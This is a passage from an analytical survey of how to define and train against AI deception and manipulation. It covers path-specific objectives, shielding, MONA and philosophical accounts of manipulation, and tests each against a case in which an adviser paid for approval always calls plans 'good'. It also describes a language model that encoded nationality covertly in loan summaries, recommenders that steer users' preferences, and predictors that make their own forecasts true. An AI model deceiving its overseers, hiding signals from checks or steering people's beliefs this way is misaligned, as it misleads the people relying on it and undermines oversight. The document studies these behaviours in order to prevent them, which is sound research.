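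Experiments can measure the score only for effects over a single step. Suppose a user's activity today affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. Calculating the score requires the user's activity after the actual posts, to find its effect on clicks, and the activity that would have followed the default posts, to find its effect on opinions. No experiment can observe both in the same user. Developers can compute the score in a simulation, or approximate it under further assumptions.

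*Impact measures*, a rival approach, penalise a system for moving a person's preferences away from what they would otherwise have been. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, points out that this gives the system an incentive to stop people from developing new interests. A path-specific objective rewards neither changing a person nor keeping the person the same. But the paper also notes that such an objective does nothing to prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers, which can form without anyone intending them.

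### An ice-cream cone and a recommender

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method in a small world where an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. The researchers treated the person's position as the delicate state and fixed it at "on the path".

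An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent takes the long path and gets 1, because it calculates rewards as if the person never moves, which makes the short path worthless. If pushing carried a penalty of 11, the ordinary agent's route would total −1 and the path-specific agent's would still total 1. The path-specific agent avoids pushing the person even without this penalty, which matters when nobody knows how to write one.

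Another agent took a random action 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident, and then took the short path because the person was already there. Its average return was 1.43, so it benefited from these accidents. The objective does not penalize the push. Without a penalty for delay, pushing the person and then taking the long path would score 1, the same as taking the long path at once.

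The second experiment used an existing simulation of content recommendation, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked became more loyal, using the service more. Each recommender learned to predict what its users would click on, and every ten steps copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. This selection favoured recommenders whose users had become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score used for selection, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed their natural course. They made no such change for loyalty, because they thought a service may fairly earn it by making good recommendations.

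All three ways of estimating the natural course slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. The recommenders remained about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because simulated users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more because they showed them the same topics more often.

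The remaining drift would be expected when a state is not stable. The experiment cannot show how stable real preferences are, because the simulation assumed the drift. Farquhar and colleagues also could not say whether the slower drift left users better off, because they did not know which preferences would be desirable.

### Preferences that ought to change

Holding people's preferences at their starting point or to their natural course can also produce bad advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compared eight training objectives for systems whose users' preferences can change. Each objective either rewarded undesirable influence in some example or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only optimal policy.

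In one example, a man called Bob values conspiracy content only if he already believes in conspiracies. If the system's reward is fixed to the preferences he has as a believer, its best policy is to keep showing him that content. If he lost interest, the system would draw him back in, because his old preferences would still determine its reward. Periodically retraining the user model may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will still want conspiracy content.

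Using the preferences Bob would have developed without the system avoids some of this *lock-in*, but it rules out the system helping people reach better views than they would have reached alone. It can still reward influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will not pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. Without the assistant, he would still have wanted to be a poet, so the assistant's best policy is to make him one and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

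This does not contradict the proof that a path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a system has an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy changes how that person's preferences evolve. The poet's change of heart is a side-effect of reaching his original goal, and the proof never covered side-effects. Their examples do show that a system can lack the incentive and still do what the incentive was supposed to warn about. (The next section covers other baselines.)

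### When informing people is the only way to earn anything

The recommender could ignore its influence on people and still do its job, because a post can appeal to a user without changing them. An adviser's job, by contrast, is to change what someone believes. Sahbane and colleagues tested path-specific training in two small games where one player sends signals to another, and compared it with a method that blocks only deceptive policies.

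The first was the war game from the previous section, in which a weak signaller defends to avoid an attack. The path-specific version removed the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training. The signaller could then gain only from its preference for defending when strong and retreating when weak, so it learned the honest policy.

In the second game, a number X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The signaller sees X and sends one of the three numbers, and the target bets on what X is. The signaller usually gains only when the target bets correctly. But one time in ten, it would gain more if the target bet on the next number up, counting 0 as the number after 2. The signaller can report X every time, or it can lie in those cases. The target does best to follow the signal either way, since even the lying signaller is truthful nine times out of ten.

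With the arrow removed, the signaller's messages don't affect its reward, so every policy is equally good and the signaller learns nothing. The target must guess, and is right a third of the time. Sahbane and colleagues observe that a path-specific objective of this kind prevents a system from teaching, persuading or coordinating with people as well as from deceiving them.

Their alternative, called *shielding*, leaves the signaller's influence in place. Training starts from a reference policy that is known to be safe. Whenever the program finds a policy with a higher reward, it checks that policy against the definition of deception in every setting of the game, measuring intent against the current reference. If no setting involves deception, the new policy becomes the reference. Otherwise the program rejects it.

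| Training | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Honest | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest | Honest |

Both games last one step, the target's policy never changes, and the best policies are easy to work out by hand. When a problem has too many settings to check them all, Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. They do not know whether shielding would reliably produce good policies in other problems. The results therefore show that the definition is precise enough for a program to enforce, which most definitions of manipulation are not, but they do not show that anyone could enforce it on a language model.

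The check depends on a safe starting policy. Suppose the adviser rewarded for approval starts out always reporting "good". That policy has no advantage over itself, so the check finds no intent, and hence no deception, and certifies the policy it was supposed to block. To choose a safe starting policy, someone has to know what honest behaviour looks like before training starts.

The plan-approval case gives the same result as the number game. Suppose the developer treats the overseer's belief as delicate and holds it at 0.3, its value without a report. In the scoring model, the overseer then rejects every plan, so both advisers earn 0 from all four of their possible policies. The shared-payoff adviser therefore has no reason to inform her, and the approval-paid adviser has no reason to lie.

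| Training | Shared-payoff adviser learns | Overseer gets | Approval-paid adviser learns | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To report truthfully | 0.3 | Always to say "good" | −0.4 |
| Path-specific, belief held at 0.3 | Nothing | 0 if she ignores it | Nothing | 0 if she ignores it |
| Shielding from a truthful start | To report truthfully | 0.3 | To report truthfully | 0.3 |

The zeros in the middle row are based on the assumption that she knows the reports are worthless. In reality the reports still reach her, because the objective cuts the path only in the calculation. If she trusts an adviser that has learned nothing and reports at random, she approves half of the good plans and half of the bad ones, and her expected value is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.2.

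Choosing another default does not help. If the developer instead assumes that she believes whatever a truthful report would have told her, every policy earns either adviser 0.3. The report affects the reward only through her belief, so with that path cut, neither adviser can learn from the reward which report to give.

A direct reward for accuracy would give the advisers something to learn from. In the war game, the signaller's preference for acting according to its strength played a similar role. If each true report added 0.1 to an adviser's reward, both advisers would report truthfully when the overseer's belief is held at 0.3, since nothing else would affect their reward. In ordinary training, the bonus would be too small to change the behaviour of the adviser rewarded for approval, which would receive 1.03 on average by always saying "good" and 0.4 by telling the truth. But to give the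 bonus, the developer needs plans of known quality to train on. Shielding has the same requirement, since its check has to detect when the overseer's belief is false.

### Later training objectives

More recently, in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximise only the reward for its current step, so that it gains nothing from setting up later rewards. To keep the system useful over longer tasks, an overseer adds a reward for how helpful each step seems likely to be. The paper describes the frozen user model as a special case of this method.

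In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its own summary. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model did not learn to do this with MONA, but the hidden signal returned when the reward for a summary came from the loan decision that a second, frozen model made after reading it. The overseer therefore has to forecast an action's effects without feedback from what the action went on to cause.

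MONA would remove the reason to build up a person's reliance over many rounds, which the adviser in Oberman's model did in its longer sessions. It does not protect the overseer within a single step, because the system still has an incentive, as Farquhar and colleagues state, to make a human rater think its action will turn out well. In the plan-approval case, which has only one step, the adviser rewarded for approval would still call every plan good.

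The same counterfactual method can protect an overseer's ability to correct a system. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) rewards each action according to the value it would have if the system rejected any update to its goals, and adds a small bonus for accepting updates. The system receives this reward before it carries out the action. The reward therefore excludes the effect of an update on the system's old goal, and the bonus makes accepting the better choice. Unlike a report to an overseer, an action here keeps its ordinary value after the developer cuts the causal path from influence to reward, so the system can still learn from the reward.

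*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, excluding all the consequences of a system's deployed answers from its training. It describes a predictor that learns only to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of evidence. In the plan-approval case, this would mean scoring the adviser on how well its estimates fit the evidence about plans, whatever the overseer did with them. The adviser could then learn to be informative without any reward that depends on what she believes.

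One difficulty is that predictions can make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If a predictor forecasts a chance of between 25% and 75% that the number will rise, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could therefore push the number towards a target while remaining perfectly accurate. To address this, they require training to treat equally likely futures alike. This rules out a predictor that favours a target on one side of zero over the matching target on the other side, but not one that keeps pulling the number back to zero. They acknowledge that it is hard to certify from a system's behaviour that the requirement has been met, and they support the requirement with formal arguments, not experiments.

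By contrast, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lets the system take its influence on people into account. The system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being, under constraints that include a limit on how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. This leaves room for teaching and advice. But a limit on the size of a shift cannot distinguish the two advisers, because a true report of "good" and a false one both move the overseer's belief from 0.3 to 1.

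## What makes influence manipulative when no false belief is caused

Carroll and colleagues show that manipulation can rely on the truth, using the example of someone who tells a traveller about real, recent plane crashes to keep her at home. If the stories convince her that flying is dangerous, the speaker has misled her with true statements, and the definition of deception in the 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues can cover the case. But the stories might make her too frightened to board even though she knows how rarely planes crash and still believes that her flight would be safe. The speaker has then changed her plans without causing a false belief, in a way that many people would call manipulative.

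Under the behavioural definition of belief, whether she believes the plane will crash depends on how her fear responds to evidence. If she would stay at home even after learning for certain that the plane would land safely, she does not count as believing that it will crash, so the speaker has not deceived her. But if that certainty would get her on board, she counts as believing it will crash, even though she would sincerely deny it. A definition based only on what people act on can therefore count a fear as a belief.

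Carroll and colleagues regard deception as a special case of manipulation, which they describe along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A definition can omit some of these, but each omission has a drawback. For example, a definition without intent might count as manipulation any covert, harmful behaviour that a system has an incentive to perform. Carroll and colleagues consider this somewhat too lax, because it would include a system that behaves this way once by accident, while trying random actions during training, and never does so again.

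Earlier sections covered incentive and intent, which concern the system. To explain what is wrong with frightening the traveller, a definition must also refer to what happens to her.

### Benefit to the system and a fault in the person's thinking

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition for systems that act only by producing text. Such a system's communication is manipulative if:

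1. a person registers something from the system;
2. she responds in a way that benefits the system; and
3. her response results from at least one of three causes: the system bypassed her rational deliberation, she adopted a faulty mental state, or she is under pressure because the system will impose a cost on her if she does not do what it says.

The second clause separates manipulation from error. A system may upset or confuse people for many reasons, including chance, but if their response benefits the system, its training may be encouraging the behaviour. Definitions of manipulation between humans often omit this clause because it is unclear what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator. Kenton and colleagues think the clause suits language systems better, since developers often know what objective a system is trained to maximise.

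The third clause combines three philosophical accounts of manipulation, none of which covers every case. The idea of a faulty mental state comes from an account of manipulation as trickery, and it includes faulty desires and emotions as well as false beliefs. It therefore covers the traveller, whose fear is out of proportion to a danger she knows is small. But peer pressure and emotional blackmail are not obviously trickery, so the definition adds pressure. In one of the paper's examples, a system threatens to stop talking to someone unless she complies.

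Kenton and colleagues leave out intent because it is difficult to attribute to existing AI systems, and perhaps to future ones.

They admit that the result may be too broad. Graphic pictures of the damage caused by smoking may bypass deliberation, but they don't obviously manipulate anyone. A moving story plays on its readers' emotions, and some jokes work by making listeners briefly believe something false. For safety, they would still rather know about all such behaviour, including the harmless kind. A system could also exempt some of these cases by making clear that it is providing entertainment.

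That reply is reasonable for a monitoring tool, where a person reviews each alarm, but it works less well for a training penalty or a legal ban. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that an either-or definition produces the false alarms of every condition in it. Such a definition also makes remedies hard to choose. A label that discloses an influence may help against hidden influence but do nothing against pressure, so "designing against manipulation" would mean something different for each kind of influence. Training a classifier to recognise manipulative text does not avoid the problem, because the words alone do not show whether a sentence such as "You promised to give it to me!" is part of a guilt trip or an ordinary conversation.

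Like the incentive test, the benefit clause can miss manipulation that a system has merely copied from text on the internet. Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception has the same clause, where benefit can mean either success at the training objective or success at a goal inferred from the system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) considers the training objective too narrow a measure and argues that inferring goals from behaviour brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences to software.

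In the plan-approval case, the definition clearly counts it as manipulation when the adviser who is paid for approval reports that a bad plan is good. The overseer's approval benefits the adviser and results from a false belief, which is a faulty mental state. When the plan is good, however, her approval benefits both advisers, her belief is true, and she is under no pressure. Under the definition, both advisers then manipulate her if trusting a report counts as bypassed deliberation, and otherwise neither does.

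### Covertness

Manipulation can also be distinguished from persuasion by whether the person is aware of the influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. They argue that it can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to people's autonomy.

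Carroll and colleagues also think influence probably has to be covert to be manipulative. Someone who does not know that a system is trying to change her cannot consent to the change, and may fail to resist a change she does not want. They say that influence she is aware of is persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and coercion if she does not, which leaves manipulation as influence she is unaware of.

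This gives a plausible account of the approval-paid adviser. An overseer who learned that her adviser earned 1 for any approval would stop approving plans, so its influence over her depends on her ignorance. She may know just as little about how the shared-payoff adviser earns its reward, but learning it would only confirm her trust. The useful test may therefore be whether the influence would continue if the person learned how the adviser is rewarded, rather than whether she already knows.

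Some influence that seems manipulative can work even when the target knows about it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, discusses a guilt trip described by the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. He hides nothing, and she may cancel even though she understands exactly what he is doing.

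In Klenk's example, an online marketer who is an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows that the advertisers want her money. She had not planned to have children, but she begins to have doubts. If expert knowledge does not protect her, telling ordinary users how a system works may not protect them either.

Defenders of covertness reply to such cases that someone who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If she cannot resist it, they argue, it is coercion, and if she can resist it but does not, she has acted on a bad reason. Klenk acknowledges the appeal of this view, since without covertness it is hard to distinguish manipulation from coercion or from influence that people willingly accept.

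The reply does not fit Janice's case well. Under the division that Carroll and colleagues draw, her father coerced her, because she was aware of his influence and did not welcome it. But they also report a definition of coercion in which the coercer leaves the victim with only one acceptable option. Janice could still have gone to New York, so her father did not coerce her under that definition.

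Janice's case also has a weakness. Her parents' distress is a real drawback of the trip, and a considerate daughter might give it weight, so perhaps her father only told her something relevant. Another example in Klenk's paper, from the philosopher Moti Gorin, does not have this problem. An employee drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her alcohol and describes the pleasures of being drunk. He openly aims to make her relapse so that he gets the promotion they both want. She relapses, and he gets it. Nothing he says or does gives her a good reason to drink.

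Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, an attempt stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would then be manipulative or not depending on the buyer's alertness or on luck. This puts responsibility in the wrong place, because it suggests that victims should have been more watchful and that governments should teach the public to spot tricks instead of regulating the people who use them.

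If manipulation required only an *attempt* to hide the influence, the salesman would be manipulative whether or not the buyer saw through him. This change does not help with the father and the ambitious colleague, who do not try to hide their influence. Klenk adds that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject it, since they hold that manipulation succeeds only if the target is unaware of it.

Applying the condition to AI systems also requires deciding what has to be hidden, which could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or the fact that software produced the message. Klenk points out in the 2024 paper that if hiding the last of these is enough, every unlabelled piece of AI-generated text is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will suit every context. They also warn that asking users whether a system changed them may prompt them to say yes. They suggest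 instead measuring how well users understand the system, but even its designers may not understand it fully.

Reducing covertness can help even if it is not part of the definition of manipulation, because users who know how a system works can at least decide whether to use it. For an overseer, a reliable statement of what her adviser's reward depends on would be more useful than most other disclosures, because she could use it to judge how much to trust a report of "good".

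### Bypassed reason

The traveller and the recovering alcoholic both know what is happening to them, but something other than good reasons determines what they do. This suggests defining manipulation by how it affects reasoning. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines a manipulative output as one likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade her decision-making.

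They draw on a distinction by the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby. *Reason-bypassing* influence works outside a person's awareness. *Reason-countering* influence triggers emotions or desires that she is aware of but that go against her considered judgement. Reason-countering fits the traveller's case well, since she judges that she should fly but is too afraid to do it. It also allows for open manipulation, which a covertness requirement would exclude.

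An appeal to emotion can pass this test. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that emotions can inform good reasoning. If the traveller's airline had a terrible safety record, fear would be an appropriate response to the crash stories, and staying at home would be consistent with her judgement.

Klenk (2024) objects that bypassing reason is too broad a criterion for manipulation because trusting testimony also bypasses reason. People often accept what a credible source tells them without thinking through the evidence, but that doesn't mean the source manipulated them. Mental shortcuts raise the same problem. Choosing an option because one recognises its name involves little deliberation, but it can be sensible when recognition correlates with quality. Klenk also finds the criterion too narrow, since charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without seeming to bypass reason.

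An overseer who relies on a more capable system wants its advice because she cannot assess plans herself. If accepting testimony without checking it counts as bypassing her reason, an honest adviser manipulates her every time she trusts it, and it can avoid manipulating her only by giving advice she could have worked out alone.

A defender of the condition could reply that the person approving the plans reasons about the source instead of the plan. As the discussion of deception showed, approving plans reported as "good" is her best policy as long as no more than about 43% of advisers are approval-paid. If she has thought about this and decided to trust the reports, accepting the next one does not bypass her reason, so the condition no longer counts the honest adviser as manipulative. But the same reasoning supports her trust when the approval-paid adviser truthfully calls a good plan good,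 so the condition does not distinguish the two advisers in that case.

Tarsney would drop the focus on how people reach their beliefs and choices. An adviser might be so trustworthy that people believe it without deliberation, or it might use their intuitions to lead them to wise choices. Tarsney thinks it matters more whether people would endorse the beliefs and choices they end up with.

### Influence careless of reasons

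Klenk also defines manipulation in terms of reasons, but places the fault in how someone chooses a means of influence rather than in how the target responds to it. Under the 2021 definition, a manipulator aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Whether influence is manipulative depends on the method, not on whether good reasons exist. A salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits the buyer still manipulates her if he chose his pitch only because it would work. The person who tells the traveller about plane crashes is careless in this sense if any other frightening story would have worked as well. The ambitious colleague is also careless, because he does not care whether his victim has any reason to drink.

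Klenk later renamed the condition *indifference*, because "careless" might suggest that manipulators are lazy, when they often plan with great care. An indifferent manipulator aims to influence someone effectively, but does not choose the means of influence in order to reveal reasons.

The account can also apply to software without attributing intentions to it, because Klenk replaces the manipulator's aim with the function of an output. If a recommender suggests another video because such suggestions keep people watching, the suggestion's function is to hold attention, not to reveal a reason to watch. Similarly, a website owner can use a tool that tests several page designs and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning design may rely on a manipulative trick that nobody chose or noticed. The indifference account counts this as manipulation, while an account that requires an intention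 to trick people does not.

Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference would be evidence of manipulation. In the plan-approval case, an adviser with that aim would report truthfully. The shared-payoff adviser does this for every plan, but the approval-paid adviser does it only when the plan is good. A test of a single conversation about a good plan would therefore find nothing wrong with the approval-paid adviser's report. To see the difference, one has to compare the two advisers' whole policies. One could then say that the approval-paid adviser's true report was also indifferent, because the adviser would have sent it whatever the plan was like.

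On that reading, a true report can be faulted for indifference even though it leaves the overseer with a true belief and a good decision. Some people will think this goes too far. Consider a barrister who would use any permitted trick to win but presents only sound arguments because the case happens to be excellent. The jury hears exactly what it would have heard from a more scrupulous barrister, yet on Klenk's account this barrister acts manipulatively and the scrupulous one may not.

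Klenk can accept this result for two reasons. The definition describes manipulative *action* and leaves open whether the target has *been manipulated*. It also does not make manipulation wrong by definition. Parents who get small children to bed by whatever method works are manipulative under the account, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. It therefore takes a further argument to show that an indifferent system has done anything objectionable.

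Klenk also acknowledges that nobody has specified precisely what it takes to reveal reasons to someone, and that all generative AI might count as manipulative if producing likely text never reveals reasons. A definition that classified every system as manipulative would not help anyone choose between them. The comparison of policies reduces this risk because it tests whether a system's outputs depend on the relevant facts. But it requires knowing what a reason-revealing system would have said, which in the overseer's case means knowing which plans are good.

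### Harm and the baseline for measuring it

Some apparent cases of manipulation do good, as Carroll and colleagues point out, though they expect many people to assume that manipulation is objectionable because it harms people. For example, when a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, many more people are registered, largely because changing a default takes effort. EU law nevertheless makes significant harm a condition of its ban on manipulative AI, as a later section explains.

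Harm is as hard to connect with bypassed reason as with covertness. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulating someone wrongs her to some extent even if she benefits, because it fails to respect her autonomy. Honest persuasion can also end badly, as when one person gives another good reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal and neither knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A definition based on outcomes would classify this honest advice as manipulative and exclude manipulation that turned out well.

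Outcomes have to be measured against something. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This definition is easy to apply when the payoffs are known. An overseer without an adviser rejects a bad plan and gets 0, so an adviser that calls the plan good leaves her worse off by 1. But there is no agreed payoff for a change in someone's political opinions or tastes. Researchers have instead measured how far a system moves people from some *baseline*.

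Whether influence counts as manipulative can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose an overseer gives a new plan a 0.3 chance of being good. Without an adviser, she would have heard rumours over the following week and dropped to 0.1. If she had studied everything publicly known about the plan, she would have settled on 0.8. An adviser's argument takes her to 0.7. This is 0.4 from her starting estimate, 0.6 from the estimate she would have reached without the adviser, and only 0.1 from the one she would have reached after careful study.

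#### The person's initial state

The simplest baseline is what the person believed or wanted at the start, since using it requires no prediction about what would have happened otherwise. But Carroll and colleagues object that people change without anyone manipulating them, and that many changes are good. For example, a news service that keeps its readers informed changes their beliefs every day.

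Using this baseline treats a person's present views as deserving special protection, however she came to hold them. An overseer who starts out misinformed would count as harmed by anyone who corrects her. This value judgement is easy to overlook because leaving someone's views unchanged seems neutral.

#### The change expected without the system

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared both the initial baseline and a second one, which they call *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, this would be how someone's preferences would develop if she could see and process all the available content herself. Since nobody can observe such a person, they used the preferences that users would develop if a recommender showed them items at random. (The natural distributions in path-specific training serve a similar purpose.)

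They then measured the gap between the user whom the recommender had shaped and the user in the baseline:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ].

Here xₜ is the item the user chose at step t, uₜ represents her preferences then under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ represents her preferences then under the baseline. The products measure how much she values the item in each case. For example, if she chose ten political posts and valued each at 0.8, but would have valued each at 0.3 under the baseline, D is 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5.

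The measure D can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If she would have come to value the same posts at 1 without the recommender, D is 10 × (0.8 − 1) = −2. D compares how much she values the posts with how much she would have valued them without the recommender. It does not directly measure how different her preferences are from those she would otherwise have had.

To test these measures, the 2022 study simulated users who gradually adopted preferences that were easier to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which created an incentive for a recommender to shift users toward those preferences. One kind of recommender optimised only for immediate engagement, and another for long-term engagement. Penalised versions were trained on engagement and on how much users would have valued the same items under each of the two baselines, with all three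 scores weighted equally.

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users would have disliked its choices if they had kept their original tastes. With the penalty, its engagement fell by about 30% and both baseline scores rose sharply. The higher sum was expected, since the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it. The measures also worked with estimated preferences, which is a more useful result. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommender on a user model learned only from users' past choices, the sum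 was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without.

They caution that the results may not carry over to real people. They designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users, and their method assumes knowledge of how preferences lead to choices. They also describe the baselines as lists of shifts they trust, not as accounts of which shifts are good. A policy that departs from the baselines deserves a closer look but may be harmless.

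The random recommender was not a neutral standard either, because its users in the simulation drifted too, towards a different region from the one the ordinary recommenders drove them to. The 2023 paper raises the question of what "without the system" should mean for a real service: random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's recommendations, or no platform at all. Each would leave people with different views. It also raises the question of what to do if people would have become more polarised on their own. Using the natural course as a baseline implies that the influences already acting on a person, such as the rumours the overseer would have heard, are more acceptable than the system's.

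The same paper suggests asking people what they want to want. A social media company could ask users how much time they would like to spend on its service next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This gives users' own judgement more weight. But someone still has to decide which wishes to respect, and a company may lose money by respecting them. Users' later approval is also weak evidence when the system may have produced it.

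#### What the person would endorse on reflection

Tarsney's baseline is the view a person would reach under *semi-ideal conditions*, in which they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and have had enough time to think about the question, given its difficulty. The conditions are only "semi"-ideal because they do not assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions, so researchers could approximate them with real people.

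On this account, a statement is *deceptive* about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney suggests a simple version for choices, in which a statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something she would, on reflection, regard as worse than what she would have chosen without it. She endorses what would be appropriate in her actual circumstances, which may differ from what she would do if she already had all the information.

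Under these definitions, the crash stories do not deceive the traveller about the flight's safety, because they leave her belief about the flight unchanged. But they make her stay at home, and they are manipulative if she would endorse flying after informed reflection. If reflection would instead lead her to stay at home, perhaps because the airline has a poor record, the same stories are not manipulative, even if the speaker's only aim was to frighten her.

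A statement can also be deceptive without being manipulative. Suppose the public evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that a plan is good, and an overconfident adviser raises the overseer's estimate from 0.3 to 1. The gap between her estimate and the endorsed belief of 0.6 grows from 0.3 to 0.4, so the adviser has deceived her. But she approves any plan that she thinks has at least a 0.5 probability of being good, so she makes the choice she would endorse.

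Tarsney defines manipulation only by its effects because a system that can persuade its operators to do something dangerous is a threat whatever is going on inside it. For the same reason, he rejects a definition he attributes to Carroll and colleagues, under which a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were intentionally and covertly pursuing an incentive to change someone. A system could consistently push people in one direction even if its behaviour didn't fit any coherent set of incentives. He also thinks manipulation need not be covert, since advertisements can manipulate people who recognise them as advertisements.

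Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that such definitions include simpler and less dangerous behaviour, and give researchers little guidance about which internal mechanisms to look for. Berger would reserve the term *strategic* deception for a system that has states functioning like beliefs and desires, and that acts as it does because it wants the other party to believe something false. The objection is about deception, but it also applies to manipulation. Tarsney's definition would count a system as manipulative whether it frightens travellers to sell train tickets or only because its safety statistics are out of date.

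Which definition is better depends on what it is used for. Tarsney wants stricter standards for AI-generated content than for human speech, and a reader harmed by outdated statistics has the same complaint regardless of why they were included. He accepts that a system's intentions could help predict how widely it will mislead people. An overseer deciding whether to trust the system's next report needs such a prediction, so Berger's objection has more force in that case.

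To measure the effects, researchers would have to compare people's beliefs or choices before and after hearing from the system with those they endorse after extended study. Tarsney estimates that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours, and developers can easily produce many variants of it. He therefore proposes using other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context. He would train them partly on the results of sustained human inquiry, and that inquiry would have to be repeated only for each new generation of systems.

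The baseline is subjective by design. An objective standard, based on what is true or good for people, could permit a system to conceal evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people keep a justified belief in vaccines, or to exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise. Tarsney does not want developers or regulators to decide when such paternalism is justified.

This ranks a person's own informed verdict above both the truth and her interests, which is itself a value judgement. A statement that leads someone to a cruel or self-destructive choice is not manipulative if she would endorse that choice after reflection. The words "relevant" and "adequate" require further judgements, because somebody has to choose which records to show her, in what order, and when she has had long enough to think. On a divisive question, these choices could affect her verdict as much as the statement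 being tested.

The standard also has a problem when the adviser knows something the public does not. Suppose that, after careful study of all the public evidence, the overseer would assign a probability of 0.2 to the plan being good, but the adviser has seen directly that it is good. The adviser's true report raises her probability from 0.3 to 1, further from 0.2, and leads her to approve a plan she would have rejected on the public evidence. Taken literally, Tarsney's definitions count the report as both deceptive and manipulative. One repair is to add what the adviser saw to the information she reflects on. She would then need a way to get that information without relying on the adviser's word, and enough ability to understand it.

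## Do the definitions separate conviction from steering?

When the plan is good, the two advisers in the plan-approval case make the same true report and are hard to tell apart using the definitions of incentive and intent. The same difficulty arises beyond this case. The argument below is a reconstruction from those definitions, and none of the papers proposing them states it in full.

1. An adviser that convinces an overseer with good reasons gets its result through her belief, just as an adviser that steers her does.
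2. In a single exchange, the two advisers can have the same causal diagram, the same incentive and the same intended outcome.
3. A definition that depends only on the diagram, the incentive and the intended outcome must give the same verdict wherever all three are the same.

If the premises are true, no definition of this kind can separate conviction from steering in every exchange.

### Testing the premises

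The first premise could mean that an adviser acts through the overseer's belief, or that it gains by doing so. Any adviser that changes her decision by informing her acts through her belief, but it gains by this only if its reward depends on her decision, as the shared-payoff adviser's does. An adviser rewarded only for the accuracy of its reports gets the same reward whether or not she believes them, so the premise fails under the second reading. A developer who has plans of known quality to train on could therefore reward accuracy alone, and the argument would not apply to the resulting adviser.

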